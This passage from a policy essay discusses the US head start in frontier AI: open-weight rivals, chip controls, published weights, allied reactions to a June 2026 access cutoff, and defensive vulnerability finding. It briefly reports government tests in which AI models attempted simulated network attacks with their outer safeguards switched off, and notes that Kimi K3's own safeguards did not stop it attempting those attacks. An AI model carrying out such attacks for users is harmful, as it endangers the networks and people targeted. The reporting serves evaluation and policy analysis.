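| Complete network attacks | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

CAISI's GLM-5.2 report from two weeks earlier gives a rough guide to how the closed models score on ExploitBench. It put Opus 4.8 at 38%, GPT-5.5 at 41% and Mythos Preview at 57%, though it also scored GLM-5.2 slightly lower than the joint test did. By that measure, Kimi K3 was fairly close to Opus 4.8. The code-execution results show a much wider gap between Kimi K3 and the best models. Kimi K3 could often start an attack but never completed the last stage, which an attacker needs.

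The network test gives weaker evidence about success rates because ten attempts is a small sample. A model that succeeds once in ten tries could have a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps is more informative because every attempt counts toward it, and Kimi K3 was clearly behind on that measure too.

A low success rate may not stop a patient attacker. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, 22 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. Attempts are also cheap. AISI estimated that a full run on the same network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for the Claude models it tested. But the simulated network had no defenders, and actions that would have set off an alarm had no consequences. On a well-run network, defenders might notice the first failed attempt and block the rest.

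The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, such as the filters that screen requests, to measure the most the models could do. This is the right comparison for the head start, because vetted defenders get similar versions. But it doesn't fit a criminal choosing between Kimi K3 and an ordinary Claude account, who might well do better with Kimi K3 even though it is the weaker model. The public versions of the closed models have those outer safeguards, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

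Both institutes called the results preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of Moonshot's hosting arrangements, and Kimi K3's overall hacking score rests on ExploitBench alone. AISI's earlier study found that GLM-5.2 had matched the leading models of February, but the leaders then improved unusually fast with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. AISI says its estimate of four to seven months doesn't predict whether open-weight developers can match that improvement as quickly.

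### Why rivals catch up and leaders stay ahead

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown offer a simple model of how AI capabilities spread. The cost of training a model to a given level falls each year as chips get cheaper and training methods improve. More developers can then afford to reach that level, which the paper calls the access effect. But the leading developers can use the same improvements to train stronger models than before, which the paper calls the performance effect. A capability can therefore spread widely while the same few companies stay ahead.

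For an example, take the estimate by Ho and colleagues in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability about sixfold a year. If the leader has R times as much computing power as the rival, and the computing needed falls by a factor of g each year, the rival reaches the leader's old level after

t = log R / log g years.

With R = 10 and g = 6, t is 1.29 years, or about 15 months. The table gives t in months for other values of R and g.

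| Rival's computing power, compared with the leader's | Requirement falls threefold a year | Sixfold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| A tenth | 25 | 15 | 12 |
| A hundredth | 50 | 31 | 24 |

A leader's head start grows only with the logarithm of its compute advantage. At sixfold a year, increasing that advantage from ten times the rival's computing power to a hundred times doubles the head start from 15 months to 31. Doubling it again would require ten thousand times the rival's computing power.

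Even if the leader buys no more chips during those 15 months, better methods will let it train a model that would have needed ten times as much computing at the start. It will probably also spend more. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research showing that the cost of staying at the frontier rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. If the leader's computing power also triples each year, its combined gain over 15 months is about fortyfold. But if the rival's computing power triples each year too, the rival reaches the old frontier in under ten months. Growth on both sides shortens the lag without reducing the leader's tenfold advantage in computing.

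The calculation assumes that the rival learns of each improvement as soon as the leader does, that methods help equally at every scale, and that computing power is the only obstacle. It also leaves out the months training takes. The leader will stay ahead for longer if it keeps its methods secret, but a rival can catch up sooner by copying the leader's answers, as several Chinese companies allegedly do.

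Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as many. The formula predicts a lag of around 16 months for that difference, but Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index, against GPT-5's 150.

Some of that speed may be an illusion. Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 "speculative", and Kimi K2.5 may do better on benchmarks than in real work. Moonshot may also have used better methods than the average developer, or have gained from copying. The formula can still be used to estimate a rival's computing power from its lag. At sixfold a year, a rival seven months behind should have a little over a third of the leader's computing power. Most Chinese developers have much less than that, so something besides chips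 is helping them.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate the possible explanations into two groups. Chinese developers have their own chips, researchers and data. They also get help from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, training environments they buy, and the use of American models in their work. The article asks what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down, and argues that this depends on how much of China's ability comes from each group. The same division matters for a policy of restricting access. If American help accounts for much of China's progress, stricter APIs and better security could lengthen the lag. If it accounts for little, they would mostly cost American companies customers.

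The performance effect is also more useful for some purposes than for others. An air force that wants better planning software than its enemy benefits from staying ahead, however good the enemy's software becomes. But having a better model doesn't help a government keep terrorists from making a pathogen once the terrorists' own model is good enough to help them make it.

### Do chip controls help?

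If computing power decides who is ahead, selling China fewer chips should lengthen its lag. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Supporters say this has held Chinese developers back, while critics say it has led them to manage without American technology.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the basic case for chip controls, which is that developers with less computing power build worse models and find it harder to run experiments. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Chip controls contribute to that gap, but American companies have also raised far more capital, so some of the gap would remain even if China could buy any chip it wanted.

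Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He had little reason to exaggerate his company's weakness, though he might have hoped to get the ban lifted.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template". They argue that the gap with China narrowed during three years of tightening. In their view, the controls pushed China to build a cheaper, self-sufficient set of technologies and then give its models away. They add that China leads in areas that American export lists do not cover, including batteries, power generation and rare earth refining.

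This argument overlooks that the gap can narrow even while the controls slow Chinese developers. To know the controls' effect, we would have to know how fast those developers would have progressed with all the chips they wanted. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Chinese companies are getting more out of less computing power. The chip shortage may have forced them to become efficient, but an efficient company would presumably do better still with more chips, unless it then made less effort.

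The evidence that the gap between open and closed models is narrowing is weaker than Graylin and Rosenwasser suggest. AISI's hacking tests do show it narrowing, but Epoch found a slightly larger gap in early 2026 than its earlier average of three months for 2023 to 2025, and *How far behind are open models?* dates the smallest gap to January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Graylin and Rosenwasser also say that Chinese open-weight models now have about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. That shows how popular cheap models are with OpenRouter's customers, but it is much weaker evidence of how close those models are to the frontier.

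The controls also had large gaps for much of the three years. DeepSeek reported training V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first version of the rules, and Washington didn't ban its sale to China until October 2023. Ferren worries that restrictions on models damage alliances, but still wants Commerce to close the loopholes that let Chinese companies get American-designed chips. The November 2026 rule on chips that Chinese companies use remotely closes one of these loopholes, but it is too recent to have affected any model now on the market.

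A more serious objection is that the controls pushed China toward self-reliance by giving its companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers. But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made them a priority of its "Made in China 2025" plan the following year. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, when Washington recently allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying it, even though it was better than the domestic alternatives. They take this as a sign that China isn't putting the AI race above everything else. It also suggests that Beijing would pursue self-reliance whether or not Washington sold it chips, which weakens the claim that the controls are to blame.

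Both sides could be right about different periods. The controls may slow Chinese developers now, while Chinese chipmakers are still behind, but leave the United States with less influence in ten years, once those chipmakers have caught up. That trade-off could be acceptable under a strategy that needs only a few years' head start. The supply of chips also limits how many copies of a model a country can run, so China could build a model as good as an American one and still be unable to offer it to as many users.

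Ahmed (2026) reported in late November, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that export controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. That would be a clear increase from the three-month gap in Raschka's comparison a week later. If the gap does widen, it will be hard to tell how much is due to chip controls, because American developers tightened their defences against copying in the same few months.

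### Why nobody can recall published weights

If a rival catches up with American developers and publishes its model's weights, the United States loses its lead over everyone with the hardware to run the model, as well as over the rival. American licensing rules don't bind Moonshot and Z.ai when they publish models they trained in China, and Washington can't undo a release.

Weights are files, and every download creates a complete copy that works without contacting the developer. The developer can remove the files from its website and ask hosting companies to do the same, but people who have already downloaded them keep their copies. A licence can forbid certain uses, but a criminal will ignore it. As AISI notes, the developer also permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or improve the safeguards on copies already in circulation.

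The United States has tried to stop the spread of a file before. In the early 1990s, its export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote an encryption program called PGP in 1991 and gave it away. Copies quickly appeared on the internet and then abroad. Federal investigators investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Volunteers later took PGP's source code to Europe in printed books, which the rules did not cover, and scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

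For several years, US companies that sold software openly could generally export encryption only with short keys, often of 40 bits. Such a key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher using spare computers took eight days to find one. Foreign customers who wanted stronger encryption could buy it elsewhere. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The US government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

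The controls kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for years, which presumably made some foreign communications easier for American intelligence to read. That might count as a success if the aim was delay. But the controls failed to keep the technology from people who really wanted it, and they gave foreign companies a selling point.

The comparison with PGP fits Kimi K3 better than Claude. The public had copies of PGP, as it does of Kimi's weights, while Anthropic has never given its customers a copy of Claude to pass on. A closed model is more like a bank that encrypts customers' messages on its own computers and can refuse service to anyone.

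The comparison with PGP also fails in other ways, even for published weights. PGP fit on a floppy disk and ran on a home computer, whereas Kimi K3 takes up terabytes and needs a lot of expensive hardware. A government can watch large purchases of AI chips in a way it could never have watched home computers. One skilled person could write a good encryption program from published mathematics, but only a few companies can train a model near the frontier, so a government could realistically stop them from publishing. Encryption from the 1990s can still protect a message today if the key is long enough, while a model that leads in July may be mediocre a year later. A leaked or published model therefore loses value over time, although one that can help make a weapon remains dangerous after better models appear.

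### China's draft controls on weights

China's government is best placed to stop the publication of Chinese models. In October 2026 it reportedly drafted its own export controls on the weights of frontier models, as Announcement No. 48. The draft is not yet in force, and the effect of a final rule would depend largely on which models it covered, whether it treated publishing weights online as an export, and how readily officials granted licences. The American AI Diffusion Rule had exempted published weights.

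Beijing would have reasons to hesitate before restricting the release of weights. Free weights have won Chinese developers users around the world, which Graylin and Rosenwasser regard as one of China's main advantages. But if the government believed its companies had reached the frontier, it might no longer want them to give their best models to everyone, including the American military. It could also let them publish older models and keep the newest behind an API, as OpenAI does.

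A strict version of the rule would lengthen the American head start over criminals, terrorists and most other governments, who would have to wait for somebody outside China to publish an equal model. The United States would gain nothing against Chinese agencies, which could still use the best Chinese models. Raschka's comparison suggests that the wait would roughly double, from three months to about six, if Chinese releases stopped and no third country did better than the United States. The best new open weights would then be American, and Washington could try to directly influence the company deciding whether to publish the next ones.

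## How allies respond to access that can be withdrawn

A country gets more from an American model if it can count on keeping access. A hospital group that builds Claude into its scheduling has to rewrite software and retrain staff, and it loses much of that work if the model becomes unavailable. The United States can promise allies that this won't happen, but the same controls that let it cut off China in an evening also let it cut off Canada. Economists call this a commitment problem, because the United States would gain from making a binding promise but has no obvious way to make one. The strategy's fifth premise, that allies accept the terms, depends on how much the risk of losing access worries them.

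Allies can accept the United States' power to withdraw access if they know what would trigger it. A country that would lose access for reselling the service to China, for example, can keep it by not reselling. The June 2026 order was harder to accept because, as far as anyone has said publicly, no allied government had done anything to cause it, so none could have prevented it by cooperating.

Some invented figures show how a sensible customer might react. Suppose the hospital group gains $10 million a year by using the American model instead of the best one it can download. An unexpected cutoff would cost it $40 million. Keeping a tested fallback would cost $2 million a year and reduce that loss to $8 million.

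| Chance of a cutoff in a year | Expected yearly cost without a fallback | Expected yearly cost with one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.8 million | $2.2 million |
| 10% | $4 million | $2.8 million |
| 25% | $10 million | $4 million |
| 50% | $20 million | $6 million |

The hospitals should start paying for a fallback once the yearly chance of a cutoff passes about 6%. Even without one, they should keep the American model until the chance passes 25%. The first sign of distrust would therefore be spending on backups, while American sales hardly changed. But the fallback would still weaken American leverage, because Washington could then threaten the hospitals with a loss of $8 million instead of $40 million.

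### Control of a hub

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Many global networks run through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. The United States searched SWIFT's records for terrorist money after 2001, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

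Woodward and Rogoyski apply this account to AI, treating a handful of products and the cloud services they run on as the hub. They see the June order as closing a chokepoint, and they expect coercion to drive customers away more quickly each time a government uses it.

The panopticon effect matters to allies too, because a ministry that asks a hosted model to find holes in its network sends a list of its weaknesses through an American company's computers. When the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, negotiated for access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, the talks covered how far Anthropic's own access to EU systems would extend, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

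An AI model is in one respect easier to leave than SWIFT. A bank needs the messaging service that other banks use, but a bank in Madrid can switch to a Chinese model even if a bank in Paris keeps using an American one. So American developers have to keep their customers mainly through quality, price and the trouble of switching.

### What allies received and were refused

Britain had the best access before June. Its AI Security Institute was among the few foreign bodies that could test Mythos in the spring. British officials also reviewed Fable 5 before its release, as American officials did, according to an article from CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations. This gave the British government early knowledge of the model, but British customers still lost access to it on 12 June.

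The EU started with much less access. On 12 May, Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that European banks, software companies and governments could not test their defences against Mythos. OpenAI gave the European Commission access to one of its new models, while Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, then said that the EU's AI Office could use the enforcement powers it would gain in August to get access if necessary. Allies with large markets therefore have some leverage over the developers.

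Anthropic expanded its vetted-access programme, Project Glasswing, on 2 June to new participants including NATO and the EU, according to *AI’s Cyber Threat Demands a European Response*, by IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University in Milan. But two weeks later, Mythos had still not reached any European bank, Reuters reported in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026).

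After the order, the British government spent a weekend asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one (The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). An administration official told the New York Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical", because the point was to protect American technology (Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026)). Both sources were anonymous, but their statements fit what happened on 26 June, when Commerce first relaxed the order and admitted only US institutions.

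At the G7 summit in Évian, France, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other delegates discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could have been countries or companies, use the restricted models. French President Emmanuel Macron then led talks on the idea with other leaders and with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The leaders' joint statement promised closer cooperation on AI's risks and opportunities (B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026)). Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Canada supported the proposal, but it produced no binding agreement (Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026)).

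S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's technology ministry, said American officials had assured his delegation that access "once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*). Krishnan called this an understanding, and neither government has published a text of it. On 26 June, the day Seth's article appeared, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved Mythos users at any time.

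The Indian delegation was in Washington for a meeting of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains, from minerals to chips and data centres. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel founded it with the United States in December 2025, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). By August 2026, 25 members had signed its declaration, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on expanding access to AI.

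Some members hoped that joining would secure access to models. *Conscious Dependence* (Amigo, 2026), an analysis from the Chilean think tank AthenaLab, describes the alliance as reserving frontier models for its members. So far it has not done so. The six founding partners lost access to Fable 5 in June, as non-members did. *Trump puts allies on notice* (Axios, 2026) reported that the EU and several European governments signed up in late June while the White House was still restricting their access. They may have joined for the minerals and chips, or to get models earlier if Washington started favouring members.

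ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic had promised it, but not to the newer Mythos 5.1 (Nieuws.nl, *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI*, 2026). By then it also had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra (Newman, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, 2026). Anthropic's decision came a month after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. The timing fits Regnier's warning, but the two sides had been negotiating since before the summer, so the new powers may have made no difference.

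### "Never a good idea to have one option"

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney responded to the shutdown within two days. He said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be wrong not to learn from the shutdown and diversify. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he added (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Carney had already set a goal of doubling Canada's exports to countries other than the United States within a decade, so the shutdown gave him a new example to support an existing policy.

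According to a news report carried by the Grenada Chronicle, Macron told the G7 meeting that the order was a "wake-up call" about the dangers of AI but that the limits were a bad thing, and he called the reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist". He also warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

Even members of the European Parliament who usually favour the technology industry called the ban a wake-up call, according to another CEPA article. One of them, former Meta executive Aura Salla, wanted Europe to give its own technology companies preference in the European market and build its own frontier AI. The Commission had announced a plan to reduce reliance on American cloud services, chips and models shortly before the order, so the order strengthened the case for that plan but can't have caused it.

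American officials did little to calm these worries. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, called digital sovereignty (the push for home-grown AI infrastructure) "backward and counterproductive" (Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026)). His argument would have been easier to accept before 12 June, when a cutoff was still hypothetical.

### Why a government might need the frontier

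Woodward and Rogoyski's August paper gives the fullest account of what a country loses without frontier models, concentrating on cyber defence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that over eighteen months the best public models went from making almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. Attackers therefore need fewer skilled people and can try far more often.

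Defenders can use the same AI abilities as attackers. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about, and developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. IBM found that organisations using AI heavily in security saved over $2 million per breach on average, though they may also be richer and better run. Woodward and Rogoyski worry about countries whose defenders lose access while their attackers use open-weight models or false accounts. Businesses in those countries would also fall behind competitors that kept access.

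Foreign defenders still benefit when American companies use restricted models to repair Windows or Linux. But those companies are unlikely to check the software that runs Portugal's tax office, so Portugal needs a capable model of its own or help from a vetted company that has one.

Most successful intrusions still exploit old problems such as unpatched systems and default passwords. According to the paper, a government with little money would almost certainly get more protection today from fixing those than from training a model. But the danger of losing access grows as models improve.

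### What independence would cost

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that only a handful of states can train a frontier model. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, and the fifty top-ranked models all come from those two countries. The cost of a leading model's final training run has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and should pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, a government that could match the leaders for $1 billion one year would need about $12 billion to do so two years later.

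A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. A one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion. Researchers account for a quarter to half of the cost of developing a model, and few countries have enough of them.

However, training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper over time. The paper estimates that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than $10 million in 2026. A determined state can therefore always build a model as capable as last year's. That may be good enough for sorting security alerts or reviewing code, but perhaps not for stopping an attacker who has this year's model.

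The authors recommend several cheaper kinds of independence.

| What a state would control | What it would pay for | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Where models run | Data centres at home that run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Data and rules | Laws and institutions to protect data and audit the systems in use | Modest |
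| National models | Further training of open-weight models in local languages and specialities | Under $10 million per model |
| Testing and skills | Specialists who can judge, adapt and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

These are one part of a broader plan. Governments would also negotiate guarantees of continued access, pool computing power with their neighbours and keep up basic security. Important organisations would use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. They would store its weights themselves and regularly practise switching to it.

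Running Kimi K3 as a fallback looks affordable. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips, which would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million at the price per chip implied by the paper's figure for a large cluster. A whole government would need many more chips, but the cost would still be tiny compared with that of training a rival model.

The negotiated guarantee is the weakest layer because it has the same commitment problem. Woodward and Rogoyski want published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if the supplier breaks the agreement, but a later administration could still send a letter abruptly cutting off access. They therefore suggest linking access to things allies control, such as the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines and the Taiwanese company TSMC's chip factories, so that the United States would lose something by breaking its word.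 For this to work, the Netherlands and Taiwan would have to be willing to withhold goods from their main protector, which is hard to imagine over a two-week interruption.

Britain shows the limits of the affordable measures. Its government has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing twentyfold by 2030, and capacity grew about tenfold within a year. But its main AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, still draws only about 5 megawatts, around a thirtieth of what a frontier training cluster needs. That is enough for Britain to run and test good models, but it doesn't guarantee continued access to American ones.

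### GPS and the McMahon Act

Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski write that this possibility alone led other powers to spend tens of billions of dollars on satellite systems of their own. China developed BeiDou, the Europeans paid for Galileo, and Russia restored its neglected GLONASS network. Fear of a cutoff was only part of the reason for Galileo, because European governments also wanted contracts for their industries and a system under civilian control.

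In 2007 the United States tried to make its promise more believable by announcing that the next generation of GPS satellites would not have the equipment to degrade the civilian signal worldwide. Its forces could still jam signals in a particular area. Europe kept building Galileo, which began its first services in December 2016, about seventeen years after the European Commission proposed it. European phones now commonly use both systems.

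Galileo is good evidence that allies will pay for a backup against a cutoff even if it never comes, and it suggests that they will keep using the American service. It is much weaker evidence on whether they can build a lasting equivalent to frontier AI. Galileo could catch up with GPS because satellite navigation changes slowly and a good system stays useful for decades. A European model that equalled Claude in 2026 would be out of date by 2028 unless Europe kept paying to improve it.

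In 1946, the United States cut Britain off from its nuclear weapons information. British scientists had worked on the wartime atomic bomb project, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed to continue full collaboration after the war. Few members of Congress knew of this agreement when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, which prohibited sharing nuclear weapons information with any other country.

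In January 1947 British ministers secretly decided to build their own bomb, which Britain tested in October 1952. It successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act the following summer, and the United States and Britain signed the agreement that still governs their nuclear cooperation.

Britain probably would have wanted a bomb anyway, but the McMahon Act forced it to work alone and gave it another reason to hurry. Its own weapons then made it a more useful partner, and Sputnik made Washington more eager to cooperate. An ally hoping for the same result with AI would have to build something the Americans wanted, and a model a year behind theirs would not be enough. Britain also started with scientists who had helped build the first bomb, an advantage few countries have in frontier AI.

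The case also supports the view that allies will stay. Britain accepted American bombers on its soil in 1948 and helped found NATO in 1949, while the nuclear cutoff was still in force. The more troubling lesson for India is that a president's written promise may not last. Roosevelt put his promise to Britain in writing, and within two years Congress overrode it, largely unaware that it existed.

### Build, download, pool or host

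Several governments are paying for national models. Macron called for a joint French and Indian effort in the days after the shutdown, and the British MP Al Carns cited the shutdown to argue for British models (Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*). Companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plan to design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. Building a frontier model is an ambitious goal given the figures above.

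National programmes also tend to depend on American companies. About 70% of the projects in the Center for a New American Security's Sovereign AI Index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The index concludes that building national data centres mostly moves a country's dependence from one part of American technology to another. Owning the chips still helps, because a government can keep using them after a dispute with the United States, at least until they break or become obsolete.

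Open-weight models are the quickest option, and the best ones come from Chinese developers. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. A downloaded model can keep working whatever Washington or Beijing decides, but China has drafted export controls on weights, so new versions may not be available. In July the United States was also reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. An American rule would not directly bind a ministry in Warsaw, but it might stop an American cloud company from hosting the ministry's fallback model. This is why Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep both the weights and enough hardware to run them in their own countries.

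Pooling gives smaller countries a larger budget. The EU's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion, including money for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Even five would have fewer chips in total than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 cluster, which has about 550,000. Europe would still import the chips and pay roughly twice the American price for industrial electricity. Pooled European computing could run open-weight models for every government in the EU, and perhaps train a good one, but it would not match several American companies at once.

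Some countries offer land, energy and money in return for access. The United Arab Emirates has an agreement with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus, enough to power about three million chips at the paper's rates. The UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. This is the clearest example of leverage working as supporters of the strategy hope, though the UAE made its concessions mainly for chips and data centres. After the June order, Omran Sharaf, the UAE's assistant foreign minister for advanced technology, still asked that trusted partners help set controls instead of having them imposed.

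A data center campus in Abu Dhabi can make an American promise of continued access more believable. American companies with tens of billions of dollars invested there would lobby hard against a break with the UAE, and the UAE might be able to seize the machines if Washington broke its word. Both also make the arrangement riskier for the United States if the campus holds a frontier model's weights. Serving an ally from data centers in Virginia gives Washington the most control, but it also gives the ally the least reason to trust the promise.

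### Have allies switched?

No published figures show allied governments or companies abandoning American models in large numbers since June. That doesn't prove they have stayed, because American developers don't publish their customers by country, and a company can add a fallback model without announcing it. The best-known examples of building on Chinese models, including Singapore's, began before the order.

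Predictions of a shift are easier to find. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, "at least on the margin". Kerry (2026) argued in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that the order undercut the administration's campaign to export American AI. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios that governments would work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so it benefits if governments believe this, but the same prediction follows from the hospital example.

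Those who expect allies to stay have a good deal of evidence. The order grew out of a dispute with Anthropic over a jailbreak, cut off Americans as well as allies, and lasted 18 days. Trump lifted it for everyone instead of exempting particular countries, as insiders had told the press in mid-June he probably would. European institutions then asked for more American AI. ENISA, which had no access to Mythos in May, was using models from both Anthropic and OpenAI by September. American developers also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a reason to resist another cutoff.

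But the claim that the order wasn't aimed at allies explains only why it covered them at first. Britain then asked for an exemption and, by the available accounts, Washington knowingly refused an ally. Woodward and Rogoyski also argue that governments tend to reuse a policy tool once they have shown that it works. No similar order has become public in the five months since the controls ended, which is mildly reassuring, but five months is too short to rule one out.

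Customers keep buying American models because they have no equal substitute, but the best open-weight model is about three months behind. A bank in Toronto can use Claude every day and still have a decent fallback. That is compatible with delaying China, since the bank has no reason to help Chinese users get access. But it weakens American leverage over Canada, because a bank that lost access could switch to a less capable but still good model after a few difficult weeks.

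## What a head start is worth and what it costs to keep

The first five premises are about whether the United States can get a head start. If they hold reasonably well, permitted users get a lead of a few months, since the best open-weight model is now about three months behind. The last premise is that this lead is worth what it takes to keep. If it isn't, governments and companies will eventually stop trying to keep it.

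### What the time is for

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance in a leading model and its general spread. During that time, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Her examples include training power grid operators, building the newest models into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. Many preparations against biological attacks, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling protective equipment, need no AI.

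Toner doesn't think governments can keep an AI ability from terrorists forever. She writes that something that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. A permanent ban would therefore require policing smaller and smaller computers. A temporary delay can still do lasting good, because a flaw that Mozilla repairs in May stays repaired when criminals get an equally capable model in September.

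A government can also use a lead to bargain. Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted to offer China a deal once the American lead was secure. But a rival has little reason to make concessions for something it will soon have anyway, so the offer loses value every month. A three-month lead would also leave little time to negotiate an agreement with Beijing.

### What defenders have found and fixed

The best evidence on defensive use comes from Project Glasswing, whose first partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in about six weeks, mostly in their own software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and a release from Palo Alto Networks included over five times as many patches as usual. One bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

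Mozilla's result is more useful because it includes a comparison. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, a public model. According to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026), Mozilla has since sped up its releases so that repairs reach users sooner.

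Anthropic has also searched open-source software, much of which is maintained by volunteers. These figures come from the May report, the count for late May that Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, gives in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, and the dashboard Anthropic (2026) updated in November.

| Open-source flaws | Late May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
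| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of vulnerabilities patched doubled in five months, but the backlog tripled. Anthropic may have missed some patches that maintainers released quietly, so the true share could be higher. But a patch protects users only once they install it, and the dashboard doesn't measure installations.

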